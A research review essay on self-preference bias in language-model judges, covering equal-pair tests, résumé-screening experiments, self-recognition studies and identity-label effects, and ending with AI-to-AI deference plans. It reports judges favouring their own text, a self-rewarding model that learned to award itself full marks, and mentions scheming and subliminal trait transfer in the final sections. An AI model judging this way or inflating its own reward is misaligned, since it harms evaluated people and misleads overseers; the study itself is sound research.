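Yang and colleagues compare pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality, so they don't need to correct for it. Twenty models, many of them from 2025, each answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

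Each model then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. Its bias is

(share of equal pairs in which it picks its own answer both times) − (baseline).

The baseline is the share of equal-quality pairs written by two other models in which the judge picks a designated target answer both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, picked its own answer both times in 19.3% of pairs and the target both times in 42.2% of baseline pairs, so its bias is the difference, −0.229.

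Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognize a clearly better answer, using 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. The last column of the table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | Own answer picked | Baseline | Bias | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 | 87% |
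| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 | 82% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | 0.124 | 85% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

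Of the twenty judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear bias. Llama 3.2 3B is one of those three, but only because its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the answers. Among the thirteen judges that were right on at least 80% of the clear pairs, six had a bias above 0.08, four had one below −0.08, and three fell in between. The biases are calculated from unrounded figures.

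The scores that GPT-5 and Gemini gave the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allow between answers in an equal pair. Averaging the two scores helps, and three human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. But some pairs sorted as equal must still differ in quality, and a judge that correctly prefers the better answer in those pairs will look biased for or against itself.

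A more serious problem is that the baseline does not measure the judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, which Yang and colleagues say it removes. By their definition, the baseline includes every outside pair twice, with each answer serving once as the target. If the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, it picks the target in one of those two cases. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict is stable, whatever its tastes are. Consistent with this, none of the twenty reported baselines exceeds 0.5.

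So the subtraction corrects for position bias but not for a judge's stylistic preferences. LongCat may prefer a style that it also writes in, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may prefer writing less plain than its own. (The paper's figures for separate kinds of task don't help, because its two sets disagree. Qwen3 235B Thinking's bias on explanations is 0.47 in one and 0.54 in the other.) A better baseline would be how often the other nineteen judges pick LongCat's answer in the same pairs.

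*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that models give their own image descriptions with the scores other models give the same descriptions. Twelve models described 4,500 images and scored one another's descriptions. The researchers standardised the scores, first within each judge and then within each describing model. After this adjustment, all twelve judges rated their own descriptions more favourably than the other judges did on average. GPT-4o's preference was relatively low at 0.55 standard deviations, and InternVL2.5 8B's was the highest at 3.02. These figures are relative to the spread among judges, so a high figure means that a judge differs markedly from the others, but the number of points it adds to its own score could still be small.

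### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested a setting where a biased verdict could lose someone an interview, whereas in most of these experiments it would harm no one. They used 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widely used. Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's, with the rest of the résumé hidden, and picked the stronger candidate.

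Eight of the nine models picked their own summary more often than the human one, by 26 to 98 percentage points. A gap of 98 points means the model chose its own summary 99% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then adjusted for measurable features of the text, including its length, tone, use of pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The large models still showed a gap of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time when the two summaries matched on these features. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.2 1B showed no bias.

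These features measure style more than quality, so the adjustment may leave real differences in quality in place. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the applicant's summary expresses hope for a customer-service job and mentions a friendly attitude, while GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages and four previous jobs. A recruiter who saw only these two summaries might well choose GPT-4o's.

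Two further tests reduce this concern. When the models only polished the applicant's own summary without changing its content, their preference for the new version was weaker but still exceeded 90% for some of them. Xu and colleagues also had 18 people compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own version even where people thought the applicant's was better. With human judgments as the gold label, this self-preference is unearned, although each person compared only 30 pairs.

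The results change when the rival summary comes from another model. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to Llama 3.3's by 69 points and to GPT-4o's by 28. GPT-4o preferred its own to Llama's by 45 points, but it preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39. Llama was close to indifferent, preferring its own to GPT-4o's by 1.6 points and DeepSeek's to its own by 6.7. All three judges preferred DeepSeek's summaries, which suggests that those summaries were better or that the judges have similar tastes.

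After the adjustment for text features, DeepSeek still favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama's and by 12 points over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o still favoured DeepSeek's. Measured against human verdicts, no judge showed a significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. But this test was too small to rule out a large preference. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.9 to 47.3.

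The large preference over human summaries is therefore probably largely a preference for model-written text, whichever model wrote it. Fang and colleagues found something similar with news summaries. Having GPT-4o compare DeepSeek's summaries with the human ones would test this directly. If the gap were again about 80 points, very little of it would be *self*-preference.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered the pool twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary written by the judge, and the judge picked four of the ten résumés for interview. A neutral judge would pick two of each kind on average, but résumés with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest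 in fields such as agriculture.

Xu and colleagues describe this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer, but the simulation compares them only with applicants who use no model. An applicant who used a different model might do just as well, and with GPT-4o as the judge, DeepSeek would have been the better choice.

### Are stronger judges fairer?

Chen and colleagues found that larger models were less biased and recommended using them as judges. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the bias score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. But Roytburg and colleagues, using their losing-answer control, found that bias increased with model size in the same model family on the same task.

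Both results can be true of the same judge. Suppose a judge's answers should win 60% of its comparisons, and it gives them 22% of the vote when they should lose and withholds 10% when they should win. Its overall bias is 0.4 × 22 − 0.6 × 10, or 2.8 points, because its mistakes against itself offset most of its mistakes in its own favour. If it gives other models' answers only 10% of the vote when they should lose, it still favours its own losing answers by 12 points.

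In the hiring experiment, bias rose with model size, from nothing at one billion parameters to 79 points for Llama 3.3 70B. *Play Favorites* also reports self-preference in its strongest judges and none in some weaker ones. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and the quality of a model's answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and its successor V3.2 both write highly rated answers, but V3-0324 had almost no bias, while V3.2 had the second-largest bias of the twenty models.

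Some of this conflict comes from the controls. Weak judges guess more, which inflates their scores when the control is an outside verdict. Strong models write better, so any quality that a regression misses makes them look more biased. This could explain part of the trend with résumés, where the smallest models probably wrote the worst summaries.

The losing-answer control accounts for guessing, so the opposite trend it shows is the better evidence. This makes it unlikely that scale alone will remove the bias. Bias also varies too much among capable recent models for ability to be a useful guide to fairness.

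### The figures side by side

Every control for quality leaves at least one judge with some self-preference, which counts against the view that self-preference comes only from uncertainty and from judges giving their own answers credit for being better. But several capable judges show no bias or are biased against their own text. Neither recognition nor familiarity explains this without a further assumption, such as that what a judge prefers can differ from how it writes.

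| Study | Control for quality | Judges | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Other models' losing answers | 16, nearly all from before 2025 | About 5 points of the vote on average, outside news summaries |
| Chen and colleagues, *Beyond the Surface* | Verdict of three unrelated models | Open models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −2.2 to 4.8 points for the larger judges above, 41.7 for the smallest |
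| *Play Favorites* | Regression on human ratings | 9, from 2024 or earlier | About 0.02 on the rating scale for the judges that favour themselves, negative for Llama 3 8B |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs that two models scored as equal | 20, many from 2025 | −0.229 to 0.307 |
| Koyama and colleagues | Other judges' scores for the same descriptions | 12 models that read images | 0.49 to 3.02 standard deviations |
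| Xu and colleagues, against people | Text features | 9, from 2024 or earlier | None to 82 points |
| Xu and colleagues, against other models | Text features | 3 of the same 9 | Up to 15.5 points, negative for GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 |

These figures cannot be meaningfully averaged. They are in different units, and in one row zero means agreement with people and in another it means agreement with other models. The rivals also differ, and some controls leave the effect of poor judgment in the bias estimate while others remove it.

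Measured self-preference varies even for a single judge. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own summaries over human-written ones by 79 points, but hardly favoured them over other models' summaries. Under the losing-answer control, it favoured its own wrong answers to factual questions but not to mathematics questions. On Yang and colleagues' equal pairs, it picked its own answer less than half as often as the baseline.

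## Does the judge need to know whose text it is?

The recognition and familiarity views differ on whether a judge must know, or at least suspect, that a text is its own in order to favour it. Researchers have tried to settle this by asking models which texts they wrote, disguising the author, and telling the judge who the author was, sometimes falsely.

### How well models recognise their own text

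The most detailed early study is now dated because it used Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model its own text beside text from a person or another model. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the summary experiment of the same year.) The model could tell its own text from a person's in all four collections of texts, and from other models' in three. But Llama 3's texts were often longer, and it used length as a clue. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut every text to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from a person's but could hardly tell it from another model's.

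When Llama 3 was shown one text at a time, it gave a higher probability of "yes, I wrote this" to its own text than to a person's in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection. The base version, which hadn't yet been trained to be a chat assistant, stayed at about 50%, so the ability probably comes from that later training. The model doesn't seem to rely on perplexity, which barely correlated with its answers and, used alone, would have given better results in most comparisons.

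Ackerman and Panickssery next examined Llama 3's internal activity. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and the difference between two such lists gives a direction. They took 290 pairs of texts in which Llama 3 had correctly labelled its own text as its own and the human text as not, and averaged the difference in internal activity between the two. When they added this direction as the model answered, it labelled texts as its own regardless of who had written them, and at the best settings it did so every time. When they subtracted the direction, the model labelled the texts as not its own. Adding the direction to the model's representation of a text as it read also changed the answer.

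So Llama 3 had something like an internal marker for its own text, and its claims of authorship depended on that marker. This doesn't show whether the marker affects the model's output when nobody asks about authorship, as is usual when a model judges text.

Later tests on larger models mostly found less evidence that models recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of each set. Asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

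The models did no better at naming the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

The reasoning some models wrote out suggests why they misidentified authors. They tended to credit good writing to the developers they considered best. GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake option because it believed no such model had been released. When asked who it was, GLM 4.5, from a Chinese developer, called itself Claude in half of the trials. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference.

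More recent evidence is mixed. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested five models on their own Python code and found almost no recognition when a model saw one solution at a time. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety-related questions and code, and found some recognition. They estimated how often each model would pick its own text out of a pair if the other text came from an equally strong model. The estimate was above chance in 21 of 23 cases (some models count twice, with and without reasoning), and clearly above it in 17.

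### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because models differ in how readily they claim any text as their own. In the code experiment, GPT-5 answered "no" or declined to answer on all 1,668 solutions it was shown one at a time, including its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" to at most 6% of solutions, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash said "yes" to between 58% and 97%. Since two-thirds of the solutions came from other models, a model that always says "no" is right 66.7% of the time without recognising anything.

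Barkhordar and Thapa therefore use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of its own text that a model labels as its own and the share of others' text that it labels as not its own. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the scores ranged from 49% to 58%. The highest score was Grok's on one set of problems, where it labeled 89% of its own solutions as its own, but also 72% of the other models' solutions.

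The same correction makes Bai and colleagues' results look a little less negative. Suppose a model says "yes" to 40% of its own texts and 20% of other texts. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, which is better than chance. But if it wrote only a tenth of the texts, its plain accuracy is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80%, or 76%, well below the 90% it would get by always saying "no". A score under 90% therefore doesn't rule out modest recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided the problem by comparing the probability of "yes" between two texts, so the model's overall tendency to say "no" didn't matter.

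When a model has to pick which of two texts is its own, it can't default to "no", but it can use any visible difference between them. On code, Claude Haiku picked its own solution 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3, which writes the shortest code, scored around 30% against every rival. Across 14 pairings, a model's score correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. Most of these models seem to pick the longer and better documented solution as their own, which raises the scores of models that write long solutions and lowers the scores of those that write short ones, whether or not they recognize their own code.

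Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped the code of comments, built-in documentation and type annotations, and replaced the local names with generic ones. The programs still passed the same tests. GPT-5's score against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, and ten of the twelve results they retested ended up close to chance. A simple classifier trained on the stripped code still told GPT-5's solutions from Grok's 93.9% of the time, so the code still contained information about who had written it, but GPT-5 couldn't use that information when asked.

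Quality misleads models in a similar way. St. Amand and colleagues compared recognition with each model's Elo rating, a measure of strength that the site Arena calculates from people's votes. When a model had to pick its own text from a pair, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which its rating exceeded its rival's, and it often fell below chance against a stronger rival. They also asked the models which text was better. In pairs, the answers to "which is yours?" and "which is better?" each accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. The 2024 study *Self-Recognition in Language Models* had already suggested a link between the two judgments.

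That is a problem for the recognition view, because a model may call a text its own because it prefers the text, rather than prefer the text because it recognizes it. The advantage that remains between equally strong models could reflect real recognition, but St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length, and models with equal ratings can still differ in quality on a particular kind of task.

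A model can also tell two styles apart but attribute them to the wrong authors. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to say which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually chose the solution with more documentation, which would have been a good guess for Claude Haiku but was wrong for Opus. If a judge were similarly mistaken about its own style, and recognition drove its preferences, it would favour text it had mistaken for its own.

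### A signal that the answers don't show

A model might still react to its own text even if it can't say that it wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports classifiers that identify a model's own summaries from its internal activity. Lower-casing the text, removing punctuation and matching lengths changed the classifiers' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next token as they read. Each was less uncertain when reading its own text than any other model's. In a comparison across model sizes, the difference was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of uncertainty) at about 70 billion. At that size, a model reading another model's text has in effect 10% to 50% more options for each next token than when reading its own.

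This signal is close to the familiarity described in the third view. It could lead a judge to favour its own text without identifying who wrote it. The signal also grows with model size, as self-preference did in some of the Qwen models that Roytburg and colleagues studied, though nobody has shown that one causes the other.

A model might also recognize a text by remembering that it produced it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can check a text against its own earlier internal activity, which records what it was about to write. A judge normally reads its text in a new conversation, where no such record exists. St. Amand and colleagues presented the text as the model's own earlier reply, which is closer to the original situation and should have made such a check easier. Recognition was worse on the whole, so the models probably weren't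 making this check.

### Training a model to claim another model's text

In the 2024 experiments, a model trained to recognise its own text then preferred that text. St. Amand and colleagues repeated this with three newer open models, training each to pick out its own text and then having it rank its own and other models' answers on AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of conversational replies, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B, however, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

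St. Amand and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The models thus favored the text they had been trained to claim, even when it was not theirs. The researchers take this as evidence that preference depends on authorship and not on greater sensitivity to style.

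The result is better evidence than the 2024 training experiment, because the model's preference moved to text it hadn't written. But, as in 2024, the training may have taught a habit of picking one kind of text whatever the question. Ranking several answers differs from choosing between two, so the habit would have to be fairly general to explain the result. A useful control would be to train GPT-OSS to choose Qwen's text for a reason unrelated to authorship, and test whether the model then ranks Qwen's answers higher by the same amount.

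### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng made a judge's own text harder for it to recognise, instead of teaching the judge to recognise it. In their reading-comprehension experiment, each answer consisted of a chosen option and a short justification. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's justification with synonyms.

All five main judges then voted for their own wrong answers less often. The table gives the results for four other judges. The votes are from cases where the judge's answer was wrong, while the recognition scores cover its answers in general.

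| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer, before | After two synonyms | Picks out its own answer, before | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng collected 2,500 human comparisons of original and altered answers and found no difference in quality. They also tested each judge on altered answers from other models. The changes affected judges much more when the answer was their own, as one would expect if the synonyms had kept them from recognizing it.

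We would also expect this result if the change had made the text less familiar to the judge, since another model's text may already contain surprising words. The comparison with outside judges is therefore evidence against a loss of quality, but it can't show whether the judge stopped recognizing the text as its own or found it less familiar.

The recognition scores in the table make it harder to believe that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, nearly always attributing them to the other model. It still chose its own wrong answers in 73.2% of cases, and it had the largest drop of the four. If its preference had followed these attributions, it should have favoured the other model.

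A second experiment, on code, gave a similar result. After another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's failing solutions, Llama chose them over GPT-3.5's correct ones 45.5% of the time, down from 77.3%. Its recognition score on those pairs was already low and barely changed (13.6% before, 14.3% after). These percentages come from only about 22 cases, and Llama's votes changed much less against some other rivals.

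The synonyms also led the judges to vote against some of their own answers that were right. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge's own answer was right, the synonyms lowered DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy by 2.8 points, although they raised accuracy for six of the nine judges.

### Why the bias came back

Self-preference and self-recognition both rose when Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers would sound like the judge. They had expected self-preference to fall further, because a smaller disguise had already reduced it a little.

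They argue that recognition works on more than one level. Even when the wording no longer identified the source, the judge could still tell which answer contained the option it would have chosen, and it both identified that answer as its own and preferred it. They conclude that changing the wording cannot completely remove self-preference, because a judge has to rely on its own beliefs about what is correct.

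That keeps the recognition view by broadening it. If a judge prefers the answer it believes is right and guesses that it wrote the answer it agrees with, it doesn't need to recognise anything before it votes. The second view is a simpler description of the same behaviour, in which the judge got a hard question wrong when answering it and got it wrong again when judging. The losing-answer control supports this, since it left Llama 4 Scout with only a small surplus in this experiment.

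If familiar wording were the main cause, giving the rival's answer the judge's wording should have helped the rival, and it didn't. The result does fit the familiarity view if shared conclusions matter more, because the rewriting kept the conclusions and made them the main remaining difference. Another possible explanation is that the judge weakened the argument while rewriting an answer it disagreed with. The human comparisons can't rule this out because they covered only the synonym version.

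To test whether judges favour their own wording or their own conclusions, Mahbub and Feng swapped the justifications. The judge saw the wrong option it had chosen with a justification by its rival, and the rival's correct option with a justification the judge had written. The three stronger judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama 4) moved towards the rival's option. The two weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, favoured their original wrong option even more.

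Mahbub and Feng read this as a sign that stronger models recognise and favour their own style, even against their own earlier choice. But strong models also write better justifications than weak ones, and a good argument for the right answer should persuade a judge more than a poor argument, whoever wrote them. Having an outside judge read the same swapped answers would show how much of the shift was due to quality.

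### Telling the judge who wrote it

Changing the label on a text tests the role of belief more directly, because only the stated author changes. Chae and colleagues used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Unlike the labels used in 2024, these don't carry any particular model's reputation. The ten judges were recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Each model chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the judges scored these selections from 1 to 7. The judges were not rating the models' own writing, so no model's writing style could show, but a simple classifier still attributed 50.7% of selections to the correct model out of ten. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels.

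The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the label "another language model", and it had the same effect when it was false. The actual source of the selection changed the score by 0.02, which was not significant. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, by 0.28, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's, by 0.34.

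The same labels also changed scores for research proposals, which are much closer to what judges grade in practice. On a scale from 1 to 10, a proposal labelled as the judge's own gained 0.20 points overall and 0.24 for novelty, but lost 0.12 for feasibility. Perhaps the judges associate model-made proposals in general with bold but impractical ideas, and the label strengthened that association.

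Chae and colleagues found no self-preference without labels, but only on average. The spread between judges (0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion) is about as large as the whole effect of the labels, so some judges may well have favored or disfavored their own selections without knowing whose they were.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) varied the information a model had about its own identity rather than about the text. In the main task, the model received a list of good and bad words and had to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time in its public chat interface. Through the developer interface, where no hidden instruction identifies the model, it did so 53% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

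Adding one line that told the model which model it was restored the preference. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. Most other combinations also reversed, though Gemini 2.0 Flash ended up close to neutral when told it was ChatGPT. Models told they were Kingo, an invented product, favoured Kingo.

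The effect also appeared in practical decisions, but it was weaker. GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot from 1 to 7. When assigned the identity "ChatGPT", it gave a GPT-based chatbot a score of 4.77 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When assigned the identity "Gemini", it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Two models took 24 such tests in total, including some on job candidates and security software, and the option linked to the assigned identity did significantly better in 20 of them.

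Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a part, because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. That is weak evidence, since a model playing ChatGPT could portray it as biased but convinced of its own fairness. A larger limitation for this question is that the models rated names, products and people rather than text that they or their rivals had written. The experiment shows that a stated identity can produce favouritism, but it didn't test whether a judge recognises its own unlabelled text and favours it as a result.

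It also casts doubt on tests that label texts with model names. If a judge used through the developer interface doesn't consistently identify itself as GPT, the label "GPT" isn't enough for it to recognize the text as its own.

Names also carry reputations. In a small 2026 experiment, three open models reviewed code and decided whether to accept it or test it first, while only the name of the supposed author changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more cautious with every named author than with none, but least cautious with OpenAI's own models. Qwen3.6 27B showed the opposite preference, and with English instructions it trusted every Claude model more than any Qwen model. None of the three consistently favoured models from its own country, and they showed no consistent preference between open and closed models. The experiment used only 63 pieces of code, with reasoning switched off, so the details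 may not hold elsewhere. But the results don't support the idea that models broadly favour others like themselves.

### The part that needs no belief about authorship

Barkhordar and Thapa's code experiment allows the most direct comparison, because it tested recognition and preference on the same solutions. With no names attached, Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's solution 63.4% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often. Correctness didn't explain the gap, which was about as large when both solutions passed their tests or both failed.

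Haiku's preference for documented code, which it also writes, is enough to explain why it favored its own code over DeepSeek's. Haiku could pick out its own code against DeepSeek's 83.9% of the time, but it also favored documented code when neither solution was its own. When it judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's, it chose the documented solution in 76% of the pairs where only one had documentation. It showed no preference for its own code over that of Gemini, which also documents its code. Its preference for its own code over DeepSeek's disappeared when Barkhordar and Thapa removed the documentation and other surface features.

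Li et al. also found that judges favoured their student models' writing but could not identify it when asked. Mistral Small favoured answers it attributed to someone else. These cases show that a judge can favour its own or related text without believing that it is the author. This kind of preference is probably the larger part of the bias, since most reported self-preference comes from experiments without names. It depends on what the text is like and what it concludes, and withholding the author's name will not remove it.

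A judge's belief about who wrote a text adds a separate bias. The best estimate of its size is the 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues measured, though only for one unusual task. This bias should mostly disappear when nobody tells the judge who wrote what. It could return if a judge learned to identify its own text reliably, and the training experiments suggest that a few hundred examples may be enough to teach this. The weak recognition found so far may not last, because few of the models tested were the strongest of their time and the largest models seem to react most to their own text.

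## Would a model take its successor's familiar style for shared values?

Some plans for managing powerful AI would have a model judge the values of the model due to replace it. Overrating those values could do a great deal of harm, whereas overrating a summary does little.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one such plan. Redwood expects that people will find it increasingly hard to avoid leaving decisions to AI systems. Under full deference, those systems would do virtually all the work of developing more capable successors, make strategic decisions and manage outside risks. The plan is to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme (to work secretly against the people they serve). These first systems would then work on aligning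 later ones and help decide whether to build and defer to something more capable.

The plan relies on the first systems being aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, which should shrink early flaws with each generation. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like it exists, but admits that nobody knows how easy it is to reach. If the systems start out well and have about a month's lead over rivals, Redwood tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%.

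All of this assumes that a predecessor can tell whether its successor is good enough. Redwood Research warns that this may be hard to evaluate, because the most important work is open-ended and nobody can check the results effectively. Redwood mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, but even an honest judge may approve the wrong successor if it mistakes familiar wording for shared values.

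In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. This is a sensible rule for a judge tempted to go easy on a related model, but it helps less when the judge sincerely takes its successor's style as a sign of good character.

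### What a familiar style is worth as evidence

If a developer trains a successor partly on text its predecessor wrote, the successor can learn the predecessor's habits of wording and layout from every sentence. It has far fewer chances to learn the predecessor's values, because recipes, bug fixes and news summaries rarely involve a conflict between aims. Later training can also change how the successor acts under pressure without changing its style.

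The successor will therefore probably sound like its predecessor whether or not they share the same values. Preference leakage suggests that the predecessor, as judge, may also favor the successor's text, even if it doesn't identify the successor as the author.

An invented case shows how much the resemblance should count. Before reading anything, the judge gives a probability of 0.80 that the successor shares its values. A successor with shared values would sound familiar with probability 0.95, and one without them with probability 0.90. Once the judge finds that the successor does sound familiar, the probability of shared values should be

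(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94,

or about 0.81. The resemblance has told the judge almost nothing.

If the judge wrongly assumes that a successor without shared values would sound familiar only 30% of the time, the second term in the denominator falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The estimated probability of shared values is then 0.76 / 0.82, or about 0.93. Among 100 familiar-sounding successors, this judge would expect about 7 to have different values, when the real number is about 19.

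The same mistake hurts a successor that shares the judge's values but has a new style.

| What the judge reads | Justified belief in shared values | Belief of the mistaken judge |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar style | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| An unfamiliar style | 0.67 | 0.22 |

A developer who needs this judge's approval would gain more from making the successor write like its predecessor than from improving the successor's conduct. If the developer also uses the judge's score as a training reward, training will push the successor toward the predecessor's style even if no one intends it.

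The errors also add up over generations. If each of three handovers starts from the same prior and no later model repairs an earlier mistake, the mistaken judge's figures imply an 80% chance that all three successors share their predecessor's values. The true chance is 53%. (Redwood Research's hope is precisely that later models would repair earlier mistakes, but a model with the wrong values may see nothing to repair.)

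A judge can go wrong even with the right probabilities if it counts the same clue more than once. One familiar transcript should multiply the odds of shared values by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the judge reads fifty transcripts and treats each as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by about 15 and ends up 98% sure. But a model's style hardly changes from one transcript to the next, so the other forty-nine add almost no evidence.

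The numbers in this case are made up, and the argument depends on the 0.90. If a developer teaches style and values at the same stage of training, from the same examples, a successor that failed to learn the values might also fail to learn the style. In that case, 0.30 could be about right, and the judge would be justified in trusting a familiar style. Whether successors in practice learn the style without the values depends on how they are trained.

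### A shared origin doesn't guarantee shared values

Two lines of work suggest that familiar style and shared values don't always go together. One concerns traits that pass from model to model without any visible resemblance. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 study. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence. A student trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, although nothing in the numbers refers to owls. The effect mostly did not appear when teacher and student were built on different base models.

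A successor is quite likely to share a base model with its predecessor, or to descend from it, so it could pick up a trait from data that a judge would find unobjectionable. In the worked case, both good and bad values might carry over this way without affecting the successor's style.

The other line of work shows models with the same origin diverging. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own reward. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it was asked in a follow-up question what reward from 0 to 9 it would give. It was given no criteria, and its number became the reward.

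Zhong ran this 60 times, 30 with each of two versions of the follow-up question. All the runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, one kind spoke as a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One had learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. After training, the claimed identities ranged from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

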